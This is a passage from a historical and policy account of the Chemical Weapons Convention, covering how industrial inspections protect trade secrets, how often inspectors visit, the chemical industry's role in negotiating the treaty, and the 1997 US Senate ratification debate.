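As a protection before any visit, each state receives a list of the OPCW's inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a state has been notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anybody from the team, which prevents it from delaying the visit by rejecting inspectors one after another.

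For Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW and the state normally sign a facility agreement within 90 days of the initial inspection. It specifies which areas of the site inspectors may enter, which records they may see, how they may take and analyse samples, and where they store sensitive papers, so the company and the inspectors do not have to renegotiate these points at every visit.

Managed access lets a site hide unrelated secrets while still showing that it complies with the treaty. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the full rules, which are in the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections. They also apply to some parts of routine visits. The site may remove sensitive papers from offices, log off computers and cover equipment, which is known as shrouding. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or documents at random instead of seeing them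 all. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into a particular area.

The company still has to satisfy the inspectors about whatever it has hidden. If the ink maker covers a new mixing machine, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway to show that the machine is not a reactor for making mustard gas. The British guide advises firms to hide things sparingly, because doing so routinely makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

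Sampling needs its own safeguard, because a full chemical analysis of the ink would reveal much of its recipe. Under managed access, a state can restrict the analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so inspectors can learn whether the ink contains a mustard agent without learning which resin makes it glossy. American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), similarly limit the analysis to checking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the inspectors agree otherwise after consulting the facility.

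The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may collect and how it is handled afterwards. They may request only the information they need for their task, and may not keep records of unrelated things they happen to notice. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, and their general duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up there. Before a team leaves a British plant, officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the company's consent.

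When deciding how sensitive information is, the OPCW considers the harm that disclosure could do to a commercial firm as well as to a state, according to its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008). Other governments can request a list of declared Schedule 2 sites with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals. The list leaves out tonnages and production capacity, which would interest a competitor most.

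If an inspector leaks a secret, the Director-General must investigate and impose a penalty. In a serious case, the Director-General can lift the inspector's legal immunity, which makes prosecution possible. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company cannot expect compensation from the organisation if a competitor obtains its process.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well these rules have worked, because inspection reports are confidential and a company that had lost a secret might not want to publicize it. The British government, which hosts about ten inspections a year, supported restoring the earlier worldwide total of 241 industry inspections a year in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). This is an indirect sign that the rules work, since the government would be less likely to want more inspections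 if British firms were regularly losing secrets to inspectors.

### What an inspection costs

The OPCW reimburses the inspected state for costs such as interpreters, transport, lodging and meals. The company provides a lockable room for the inspectors and has to take managers and record-keepers away from their normal work. American law requires every inspected facility to report its total inspection costs to the government within 90 days.

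Inspections, like the treaty's paperwork, are probably hardest on small firms. A large manufacturer has compliance staff who can spend four days with the inspectors, but at our ink factory, the person who has to explain the records may also run production.

For the OPCW, the main expense is its inspectors' time. In 2024 a Schedule 2 inspection took an average of 18 inspector-days, compared with just over 8 for a plant that makes unlisted chemicals. To save money, the OPCW often sends a team to more than one site on the same trip, and it made 54 such trips that year.

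### Plants that make no listed chemicals

At the end of 2024, 4,617 declared industrial sites, more than four-fifths of the total, were other chemical production facilities, which make unlisted organic chemicals. The category is so large because it covers nearly every carbon compound and its threshold of 200 tonnes a year is low for the chemical industry. Most of these sites have no special connection with weapons. They include plants that make methanol, a common solvent and fuel.

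Some of them, however, may be better suited to making weapons than the plants that handle listed chemicals. A large phosgene plant is typically built to make one product continuously, and our ink factory, which is on the list only because of what it buys, just mixes liquids. Many producers of pesticides and drug ingredients make a series of different products in the same reactors, and their staff are used to changing from one synthesis to another. Plants that make compounds of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine already work with elements found in nerve agents or mustard.

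The argument applies only to the versatile plants in this group, and the declarations do little to identify them. A Schedule 2 site must report whether its plant is dedicated to one activity or can serve several, and how much it could produce. The OPCW has the least information about sites in the unlisted category, which is the largest group it chooses from. Each of these sites reports only its owner, address and main activities, roughly how many plants it has, and a broad range for its output.

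The treaty postponed inspections of these plants until its fourth year. Under the Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a computer selects plants at random, with weight given to a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each plant, and proposals by member states.

Governments have disagreed about the selection method because the weights determine whose factories are inspected. Giving geography a strong weight spreads inspections over many countries, including some whose few plants pose little risk. Giving more weight to a plant's characteristics sends inspectors to the most versatile plants, and the countries where such plants are concentrated may feel singled out. A government could also use proposals by member states to send inspectors to a rival's factories, which would make a routine visit look like an accusation. The negotiators left the parties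 to decide in the third year how such proposals should work.

The Secretariat has adjusted the selection method over time. Under an approach it set out in 2014, a site that can be inspected under more than one set of rules counts as already inspected after a visit under any of them, which lowers its chance of being selected again. In 2024, member states were still discussing how well the method performed.

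### How often inspectors come

Most of the OPCW's inspections now take place at industrial sites. Its teams carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons between the treaty's entry into force and the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. But states finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, and 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024 were at industrial sites.

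Dividing the number of inspectable sites by the number of inspections in 2024 gives the average time between visits at that year's pace.

| Category | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
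| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

Individual sites can differ widely from these averages. The British guide puts the usual interval for Schedule 2 sites in the United Kingdom at three to four years. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and 196 in 2023. Returning to 241 a year, as Britain wants, would shorten the overall average interval from 25 years to 21.

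Half of the Schedule 2 sites are below the inspection threshold. A site above it that diverts material year after year has a reasonable chance of being caught. At the 2024 inspection rate, and if selection were purely random, a site above the threshold would have nearly a two in three chance of at least one visit within five years. But inspectors normally check records from the past three years, while the average site waits five and a half years for a visit, so they might miss a diversion early in that interval.

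An unlisted plant has about a 3% chance of being inspected in any one year and about a 14% chance over five years. The company would have five days to prepare, and the inspectors would have one day on site, usually without taking samples. They would be unlikely to catch a plant that had made a chemical agent for a few weeks and then cleaned its equipment.

Even a small chance of inspection may deter a commercial company, which would risk prosecution and the loss of its business to serve one illegal customer. It may also deter a government from using a busy commercial plant for long, because many employees would have to keep the secret and the records would have to stay consistent. But a government running a weapons programme receives the notice of inspection itself and supplies the escorts. It can also avoid routine inspection by using an undeclared site.

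## Chemical manufacturers in the negotiations, 1978 to 1992

The companies that host these inspections helped design them, although an earlier generation of manufacturers had opposed a treaty. Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War and afterwards lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Office of Technology Assessment considers the lobbying successful. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, even though American delegates had proposed banning the export of war gases.

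By 1992 the chemical industries of America, Europe and Japan had publicly promised to work for a ban on chemical weapons. Two firms had refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas, and the industry's trade associations had asked for inspections at more plants than governments were willing to open.

### The American change of mind

As late as the 1960s, American manufacturers were still promoting larger budgets for chemical warfare. During the Vietnam War, students protested when recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm, visited universities in 1966 and 1967. Dow, Monsanto and several other firms also supplied Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, which American forces sprayed over Vietnamese forests. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the outcry over napalm and Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their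 public image, and the large companies have avoided any association with chemical warfare since.

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, began to support negotiations for a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. It represented the larger companies, and in 1993 its 180 members owned more than 90% of the country's chemical production capacity.

The association made this support formal policy nine years later, in October 1987, when its board committed the industry to work on behalf of the treaty. It also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten major companies, who met regularly with US officials to discuss unresolved points in the negotiations. Will Carpenter, a former vice-president of Monsanto, chaired the group. According to a biographical note to his *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, he also represented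 the association to the US government during the talks.

The companies wanted checks strict enough to deter secret weapons production but light enough not to disrupt ordinary business. Nobody knew whether such checks were possible, so governments and companies began testing some.

### Mock inspections in working plants

Scientists began working on this problem before the industry did. Trapp recounts that SIPRI brought together experts from East and West between 1970 and 1972 to study whether accounting for phosphorus, an element in nerve agents, could show that nobody was making them. In the late 1970s Pugwash took experts to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. It arranged more visits in the 1980s, including to plants in the Netherlands and East Germany.

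Governments then ran their own trial inspections. A government would choose a plant in its own country, send in a team to act as international inspectors under the draft rules, and report the results to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The document catalogue of CBW Events lists an Australian paper on a trial in the chemical industry from June 1986. A list of the conference's papers shows that by early 1990 Egypt had reported on a trial and France had reported on its second.

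Canada chose a harder case for its second trial inspection, a drug factory that Merck Frosst ran at Pointe Claire in Quebec. It was harder because drug companies have valuable secrets and the factory made many products on one site. The team treated one substance as if it were a Schedule 2 chemical and focused on how the factory consumed it and mixed it into products, rather than on how it was made. The team also looked at how the inspection might affect confidential business information. Canada reported on the trial to the conference in August 1990. The finished treaty covers both consuming such chemicals and mixing them into products.

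Britain also held practice inspections at military sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) describes six of them from the point of view of a technical adviser to the British delegation. In the early ones, officials made the inspectors argue for every bit of access. When the inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded to see more.

The British let the inspectors choose which parts of a sensitive site to see. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, officials told the team that it could enter any 20% of the bunkers. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, they divided one very sensitive building into about forty zones and let the team choose 20% of those. Because the hosts could not predict the choice, keeping chemical weapons anywhere in the building would have carried a real risk of discovery. The inspectors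 never saw enough to work out what the building was for.

The treaty adopted this method, along with two others that Cooper recommends: covering equipment and logging off computers. All three are now part of managed access. British officials had tested them to protect nuclear secrets, and they now protect trade secrets in chemical plants.

### Canberra, September 1989

Until 1989 the world's chemical producers had no common position. The Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that they had been divided over inspections, mainly because inspections could expose industrial secrets. Industry representatives from the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia negotiated privately for months to agree on a statement.

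European firms had a particular reason to want a treaty. The West German company Imhausen had helped build a suspected chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. The Trench's *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Conference on Chemical Warfare* (2018) traces a reform of West German export law to this case. The cabinet made its first proposals in February 1989, they met opposition in the Economics Committee, and the final draft followed in May 1990. American officials had criticised West Germany's lax controls, but American firms also came under suspicion. In January 1989 US investigators brought charges in Baltimore over the sale of a poison gas ingredient. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient* called the case the first indication that American firms might have helped Iran and Iraq make poison gas.

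The Australian government brought governments and the chemical industry together in Canberra in September 1989, at the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries. Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, counted 65 governments (Hawke, 1989), and the Los Angeles Times counted 70. The industry delegates represented about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity.

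Chemical industry associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia issued a seven-point statement expressing their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare". They called for a treaty to destroy all stockpiles and the factories that made them, and promised to work with governments to achieve a ban. Tom Reynolds, the chief delegate of Australian industry, said that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement on anything.

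People at the conference said the last obstacle to the statement was the fear among participants from developing countries that a ban would hold back their economies. Iran and Iraq, which had accused each other of gas attacks, were both parties to the statement, but Libya and Syria stayed away.

A pledge of this kind required little of the companies, but the conference also produced an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva from then on and gave the negotiators practical advice. Its members were the American, Canadian, Japanese, Australian and British associations and the federation of European ones. The Canberra statement was made in the name of almost the whole world's industry, but associations from rich countries did the continuing work in Geneva.

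### The Army's missing ingredient

A few months after the Canberra conference, two American producers had to decide whether their opposition to chemical weapons applied to their own government. The Army was making binary weapons, shells that keep two less toxic chemicals apart until firing, when they mix to form a nerve agent. To make one of the two chemicals for its sarin shells, the Army needed thionyl chloride, which is used to make pesticides and plastics and is now listed on Schedule 3 of the Convention.

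The Army had been using stocks of the chemical built up since the 1950s. These ran out in January 1990, and production at its plant in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, stopped. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reported that the Defense Department had until 2 June to find 160,000 pounds (about 73 tonnes) of the chemical or risk losing funding for its weapons programme.

It turned to Occidental Chemical and to Mobay, a Pittsburgh subsidiary of the West German company Bayer. Both refused, telling the Pentagon that company policy barred them from supplying chemicals for chemical weapons, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990). A Mobay spokesman told Time that it was "not ethical" to get involved. Time described the two firms as the only domestic suppliers, but a Pentagon spokesman said there were other possible sources and declined to name them.

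The government could have forced the sale under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows it to compel companies to accept orders for national security. Lapp (1990) reports that the Commerce Department invoked the Act and demanded the chemical. The demand was awkward for Washington, which had spent several years pressing foreign companies not to export the same chemical to countries suspected of making weapons.

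The dispute ended without being settled on 1 June 1990, one day before the Pentagon's deadline, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons without waiting for the worldwide treaty. The text of the agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, gives the two countries' special responsibility for chemical disarmament as the reason. The two suppliers' refusal probably did not bring about the agreement, but it does show that by 1990 the policy against weapons work was more than a public statement, because the companies kept to it when a powerful customer threatened to compel them.

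### The proposal of June 1991

In June 1991 the verification rules under discussion concentrated on plants that made the listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. That month the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to open every chemical plant in the world able to make chemical agents or their precursors to random inspection. In return, they wanted inspection procedures that would let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

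The proposal suited the companies that made it. Western firms expected to be inspected under any version of the treaty. If inspectors visited only plants with listed chemicals, these firms would bear most of the burden while competitors elsewhere bore almost none. A wider pool would spread the visits over more plants, and any one plant would have a low chance of being inspected.

The OPCW's figures for 2024 give an idea of how much this matters. It carried out 200 industry inspections that year. If it had made all of them at the 631 inspectable sites with listed chemicals, each could have expected a visit about every three years. In fact those sites received 63 inspections, or one every ten years on average, because the other 137 went to plants that make unlisted chemicals. (An organisation with fewer plants to cover might of course have had a smaller budget.)

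The proposal also had a security argument, because if any capable plant could be randomly inspected, it would be riskier to produce nerve agents in an ordinary pesticide or drug factory.

The United States at first supported a broad rule on which facilities would be open to routine inspection. Officials then realised that this rule would let foreign inspectors routinely visit some highly sensitive American military facilities, because these produced or stored chemicals that the treaty would control. US negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of the facilities covered. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, because they thought inspections would harm their young chemical industries.

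Pakistan had already objected to a similar idea in August 1990, when it opposed the "ad hoc" inspections that some governments wanted to add to those in the draft. According to the news chronology printed with Cooper's article, the Pakistani delegation complained that the treaty's staff could use them as "disguised challenge inspections" and would become politicised.

Developing countries' fears about cost were not always well founded. According to notes of a 1992 meeting (Meselson Archive, 2025), Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, said that his country used phosgene widely to fumigate grain silos and that the treaty would raise the cost considerably, with a substantial effect on the economy. The usual fumigant for grain is phosphine, which is not on the Schedules, so Kamal or the note-taker may have confused the two. Even if the silos did use phosgene, their operators would have had nothing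 to report, because the treaty requires declarations from producers, not users. An importing country might still have paid more if its suppliers passed on their costs.

The negotiators extended inspections well beyond the listed chemicals, though not as far as the industry had suggested. They added a category of "other chemical production facilities", which the treaty defines by tonnage rather than by what a plant can make.

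Tonnage is easier to establish than capability, which would have required judging each plant individually. But it is a poorer guide to risk, because a verification system based on tonnage covers a large methanol plant and may leave out a small, versatile factory.

### What the industry put into the treaty

The Office of Technology Assessment says that the negotiators widened the inspections "in response to" the industry's proposal. This is the clearest case of the industry influencing the treaty's text, but the companies did not originate the idea of wider inspections. Pakistan was arguing against additional inspections ten months earlier, and the Conference on Disarmament lists a Swedish paper of February 1991 on how checks on the chemical industry should fit into the treaty. The industry associations probably made a wide inspection system easier to adopt, since governments could no longer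 say that their manufacturers would never accept it.

The same office credits the Geneva forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections are and protect business information, and says that industry experts helped shape the procedures for visiting commercial plants. Carpenter said at the time that the industry had been able "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required. The International Council of Chemical Associations says in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, its paper for the OPCW's second review conference, that it contributed to the annex on confidential information and that no major problems have arisen with the way the OPCW's staff protect company secrets.

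Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to stress the industry's role. The council represents the manufacturers, and Carpenter led their effort. The Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress and took sole responsibility for its conclusions, but Carpenter sat on its advisory panel, and its outside reviewers included a lawyer from the Chemical Manufacturers Association and employees of Dow and DuPont. None of these sources identifies the wording the industry supplied. Their general claim is still believable, because the rules on plant visits cover matters diplomats would have known little about, such as what a production log contains.

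Companies also benefited from protections that governments wanted for themselves. American negotiators often cited the industry's worries about trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that protecting military and intelligence secrets from foreign inspectors was a much greater problem in the talks. Managed access is the best example of such a protection because it originated in the British trials.

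It is less certain how much the industry contributed to the treaty's existence. Trapp considers its support critical to ratification in many countries. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a doctoral thesis on the negotiations, finds that the decisive influence was the political changes in the Soviet Union that eased international tension. The two judgements are compatible, since one concerns ratification and the other the negotiations. They suggest that manufacturers could make an agreement more workable and easier to ratify, but could not have produced one while the superpowers distrusted each other. Even after tensions eased, the industry's support did not settle every issue. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (June 1992) still listed verification in the chemical industry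 among the major issues in the final compromise.

### Why the companies supported it

American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. The Office of Technology Assessment gives this as one of the association's three reasons for its support in 1978. It explains why the industry did not fight the treaty as it had fought the Geneva Protocol, but not why it helped, since the treaty would still bring paperwork and foreign inspectors. Large companies worried that compliance would cost more than officials assumed and that competitors might use inspections to spy on them. Companies had also stayed out of military work partly by choice. The Army was looking for a supplier in 1990, and two companies turned it down.

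The association's second reason was that it would rather help write the rules than live with whatever diplomats produced. This fits what the companies did later. They made a formal commitment in 1987, three years after the United States proposed a draft treaty, and then offered technical advice in Geneva, where few members of the public would hear of it. This motive also best explains the 1991 proposal, in which the associations agreed to more inspections in exchange for rules they could accept and a fairer distribution of the burden. The International Council of Chemical Associations was still arguing for fairness years later, when it asked for controls to apply universally so that they would not distort competition. The same motive probably mattered in Japan, where so many factories would have to file reports.

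But a company could try to influence the rules and still fill an order from the Army. The industry's reputation better explains why a company would turn one down, and some scholars regard it as the main reason for the whole change. They argue that an industry with a bad name will accept expensive regulation if this repairs its image and so protects its long-term profits.

The chemical industry had an image to repair. In 1984 seven makers of Agent Orange settled a lawsuit by Vietnam veterans, and Monsanto's share was about $83 million. That December, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Some of the companies with the most damaged reputations were also prominent in the campaign against chemical weapons. Carpenter came from Monsanto. Occidental, which refused to supply the Army, had bought the company whose buried waste drove families from their homes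 at Love Canal in New York State. Mobay's parent was West German, and the Libyan scandal had embarrassed West German industry in 1989. The International Council of Chemical Associations describes its support for the treaty as an extension of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme.

The American association came out for a ban in 1978, six years before Bhopal, so the disaster can only have strengthened a position it already held. Vietnam is a more plausible influence on the original decision. The association's third reason in 1978 was that supporting a ban would be good for public relations and opposing one would be very bad. Reputation also explains the public pledges better than the long technical work, since a company that cared only about its image could have signed the Canberra statement and done nothing more.

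The hope of looser export controls came later and probably mattered less. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that the United States might eventually relax its controls on chemical exports to other members of the treaty, and that this would give American companies a strong incentive to support it. It expected the change to take several years. Such a distant benefit can help explain why firms wanted ratification, but hardly why they had supported negotiations since 1978. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members gave firms another reason to want ratification. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the US government had proposed those restrictions.

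The manufacturers acted from several motives. They had no weapons business, so they were free to support a ban, and after Vietnam, opposing one would have harmed them. Once a treaty looked likely, they had a practical reason to spend years on its details.

The International Council of Chemical Associations later described the industry's support during the negotiations as "full and unconditional". In 1993, however, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that companies would accept the treaty only if governments designed the inspection procedures carefully and kept to them. It warned that burdensome rules could provoke a political backlash. It expected few American producers to oppose ratification openly, because a ban was so popular, but expected them to lobby over the domestic law implementing the treaty.

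## American business and the Senate vote of 1997

Few American chemical manufacturers openly opposed ratification, and their trade associations campaigned for it. Even so, the Senate took almost three and a half years to approve the treaty and came close to rejecting it. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block one.

### From submission to approval

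President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, submitted the Convention to the Senate in November 1993. His party controlled the Senate for another year, but he did not press for a vote. After Republicans won control in the November 1994 elections, Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and held the Convention there.

Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) give the fullest account of the fight in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. They had campaigned for the treaty from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, so they knew the events well but were not neutral.

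As part of a deal over another bill, Helms agreed to let the treaty out of his committee by the end of April 1996, and the Senate later agreed to vote by 14 September. In the week before that deadline, more than fifty former officials of the Reagan and Bush administrations came out against the treaty. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, warned his former Senate colleagues against "illusory" arms control. The White House feared defeat and withdrew the treaty.

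The manufacturers' support did not prevent this. Their association backed ratification unconditionally, according to *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article published that week. But Krepon and colleagues report that by late August, Republican Senate staff had begun refusing to meet the industry's lobbyists.

On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. After his re-election in November, Clinton began campaigning for it in earnest. Helms held it in committee again while he bargained over its terms and over unrelated foreign policy. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted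 in favour.

### The sales at risk

Nine days before the vote, Helms's Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on how the treaty would affect American business. In the transcript, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, argued on the industry's behalf that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing, since Congress had voted in 1985 to destroy the American stockpile. He also said that companies had tested the reporting forms and inspection rules and found them manageable. The White House Working Group's campaign sheet, *Industry, business support CWC*, reports seven full trial inspections at chemical plants.

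Like Webber's association, other industry groups supported the convention. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes letters of support from the drug manufacturers, the biotechnology industry and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association. The last of these is the most relevant to the effect on small firms, because its 260 members were typically small chemical manufacturers.

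The associations also warned that American companies would lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the treaty limited trade with non-members. The United States had itself proposed these limits to press other countries to join. If the United States had still been outside the treaty in April 2000, American firms could no longer have traded Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol with companies in Germany or any other member country.

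The estimates of the loss were inconsistent. In 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association put the loss at up to $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997 it gave an upper limit of $227 million. At the hearing Webber corrected the figure to $500 million to $600 million for imports and exports together. The White House group's publicity was also inconsistent. One sheet described the amount as two-way trade, while another, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, described it as $600 million in sales.

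Helms said that more than half of the supposed loss came from one pesticide, amiton, and that American firms sold it mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. It was joining the treaty, not staying out, that would have put those sales at risk. Webber did not have the figures to answer him and promised the committee an analysis, which was not available when the transcript went to print.

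American chemical exports were worth about $60 billion a year, so even the highest estimate was about 1% of them. Webber called it the tip of the iceberg. He said Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April 1997, and he feared that other barriers would follow and that foreign customers would stop regarding American firms as reliable suppliers. That larger loss was speculative, but the trade limits meant that senators worried about the cost of joining also had to consider the cost of staying out.

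The argument about lost sales also left the industry open to attack. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested that the manufacturers might be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. When Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, raised the lost sales at the hearing, the publisher Steve Forbes replied that income from selling such chemicals to Iran or China would be "blood money". Kerry answered that American law already barred those sales. Webber said he was outraged, and pointed to the industry's long support for strict export controls. But Helms could quote Will Carpenter, the industry's leading expert on the treaty, who had once told the committee that an effective treaty might lead to looser controls.

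### What the opponents feared

Most witnesses on 15 April opposed the treaty or had serious doubts about it. Forbes, who had run for the Republican presidential nomination in 1996, argued that large chemical companies could cope with new rules but small ones could not. He suggested that some big firms might welcome regulation because it kept smaller competitors out of the market. Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, estimated that an inspection could cost a firm from $10,000 to $500,000.

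Wayne Spears, whose company of 1,100 employees made plastic pipe fittings, told the committee that he would not go ahead with a large expansion while he was uncertain about the treaty. He did not know what he would have to report, and he did not want inspectors to see how his factories worked. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that Spears would never be inspected. Biden was right about routine inspections, but a challenge inspection can go to any site.

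Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, made a more careful argument. He supported the treaty's aim and did not think the paperwork would be unduly burdensome, but he worried about trade secrets. A producer of a bulk chemical such as ethylene can license its process from an engineering company, so an inspector who sees the plant learns little of value. Dixie made small batches of specialty chemicals using methods it had developed itself. An inspector watching one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time, and Dixie would then lose its main advantage over its competitors.

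This is a better explanation than paperwork for why large and small firms might disagree about the same inspection. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee inspections of commercial plants, replied that his staff would help Dixie negotiate an agreement on what inspectors could see. Dixie made only unlisted organic chemicals, so it would have depended on the Commerce Department to request one.

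Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had evidence that chemical analysis could reveal secrets. In one government trial, a team took soil and water samples near, but not inside, buildings where workers made rocket propellant. Laboratory analysis identified some key ingredients of classified propellants. In trials at two commercial chemical plants, analysts could still detect that one plant had made a certain chemical at least three weeks after it stopped production. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the plant made it.

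The Livermore chemist whom Bailey quoted acknowledged that many of the methods used on the propellant samples would not have been used in a treaty inspection. But the tests at the second commercial plant used only a standard instrument that inspectors would bring. Bailey added that traces of a sample remain in the instrument even after cleaning, and that a dishonest inspector could collect air or water with a device disguised as a ballpoint pen. Reinsch said that escorts had procedures for controlling the instrument and that managed access would keep inspectors away from secrets, but this did not answer Bailey's point about samples taken outdoors.

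Helms also confronted Webber with Carpenter's 1989 remark that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber replied that the negotiators had since solved the problem and that Carpenter now strongly supported the treaty.

### Searches and cheats

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. To get a criminal search warrant, the authorities must show a judge "probable cause", meaning good grounds to suspect a crime. Bailey said that a country requesting a challenge inspection does not have to supply evidence of that kind, and need not name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country being inspected. Forbes thought the government would have to either violate its citizens' rights or respect them and give other countries an excuse to refuse inspections.

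Biden pointed out that the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches. He also read out some thirty federal laws that he said already let officials inspect without a warrant. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council could stop an abusive inspection request, though Bailey doubted that the Council would have enough information in time.

The broadest objection was that the treaty would not stop anyone who wanted to cheat. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not joined. Forbes said the OPCW had no chance of keeping up with Iran or China if UN inspectors could not keep up with Iraq, a defeated country under exceptionally strict inspection. He thought the treaty would give Americans a false sense of security and lead them to neglect their defences against gas. He also feared that its articles on assistance and trade would oblige the United States to share protective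 technology with hostile governments.

Kerry conceded that no treaty of this kind could be foolproof, but argued that the United States was giving up its own chemical weapons anyway, so the treaty could only add to what it knew about other countries. This was a strong reply to the charge of one-sided disarmament but a weaker one to the businesses, which would bear costs whether or not anyone was caught violating the treaty.

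### Two thousand companies or eight thousand

Helms said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000, while supporters counted about 2,000. Helms noted that the government's estimate had fallen from over 11,200 facilities in 1993 to 6,300 in 1994 and 3,000 in 1996, and he accused officials of lowering it to reassure the Senate.

Biden read out the government's explanation that many companies had turned out to be below the thresholds and that the treaty's members were about to exempt whole industries, including makers of certain plastics and drinks. This is plausible, but the lower figure was not a full census. Helms said that the government's database had no new information on 5,583 facilities and that only 668 had acknowledged they would have duties.

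For most of the 2,000, those duties were light. According to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, about 1,800 made only unlisted organic chemicals and would just tick a box for their range of output. About 140 would have to file more detailed reports and would probably face routine inspections. Kearns objected that filling in a form might take two and a half hours, but a small manufacturer might spend hundreds of hours finding out whether it had to file one. It would check carefully, since a mistake could bring a fine of up to $50,000.

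Some opponents had misread the rules. Bailey read out a letter from the oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, which estimated that compliance could cost it up to $500,000 a year. The company listed seven chemicals it expected to report, including chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid. None of the seven is organic or on the Schedules. Sterling Chemicals, another Texas firm, sent a letter under its president's name expressing many misgivings, but the day before the hearing another of its senior executives had signed the manufacturers' letter in favour of ratification.

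Both sides also claimed the support of the National Federation of Independent Business, which represented more than 600,000 small firms. In September 1996 it had expressed "serious concern" about possible regulation, and opponents presented this as opposition to the treaty. The federation said that was "100% incorrect" and that it now believed the treaty would not affect its members. Kearns replied that most of those members were businesses such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies, which did not handle chemicals. His objection was fair, since the federation's statement shows only that small businesses in general did not object to the treaty. The support of the synthetic organic chemical makers is better evidence about the small firms that would have to report.

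### The Senate's conditions

The Convention does not allow countries to attach reservations to its articles. The Senate instead attached 28 conditions to its approval, telling the president how to interpret and carry out the treaty. Some restated American policy. One called for stronger defences against chemical attack, and another confirmed that existing export controls would continue.

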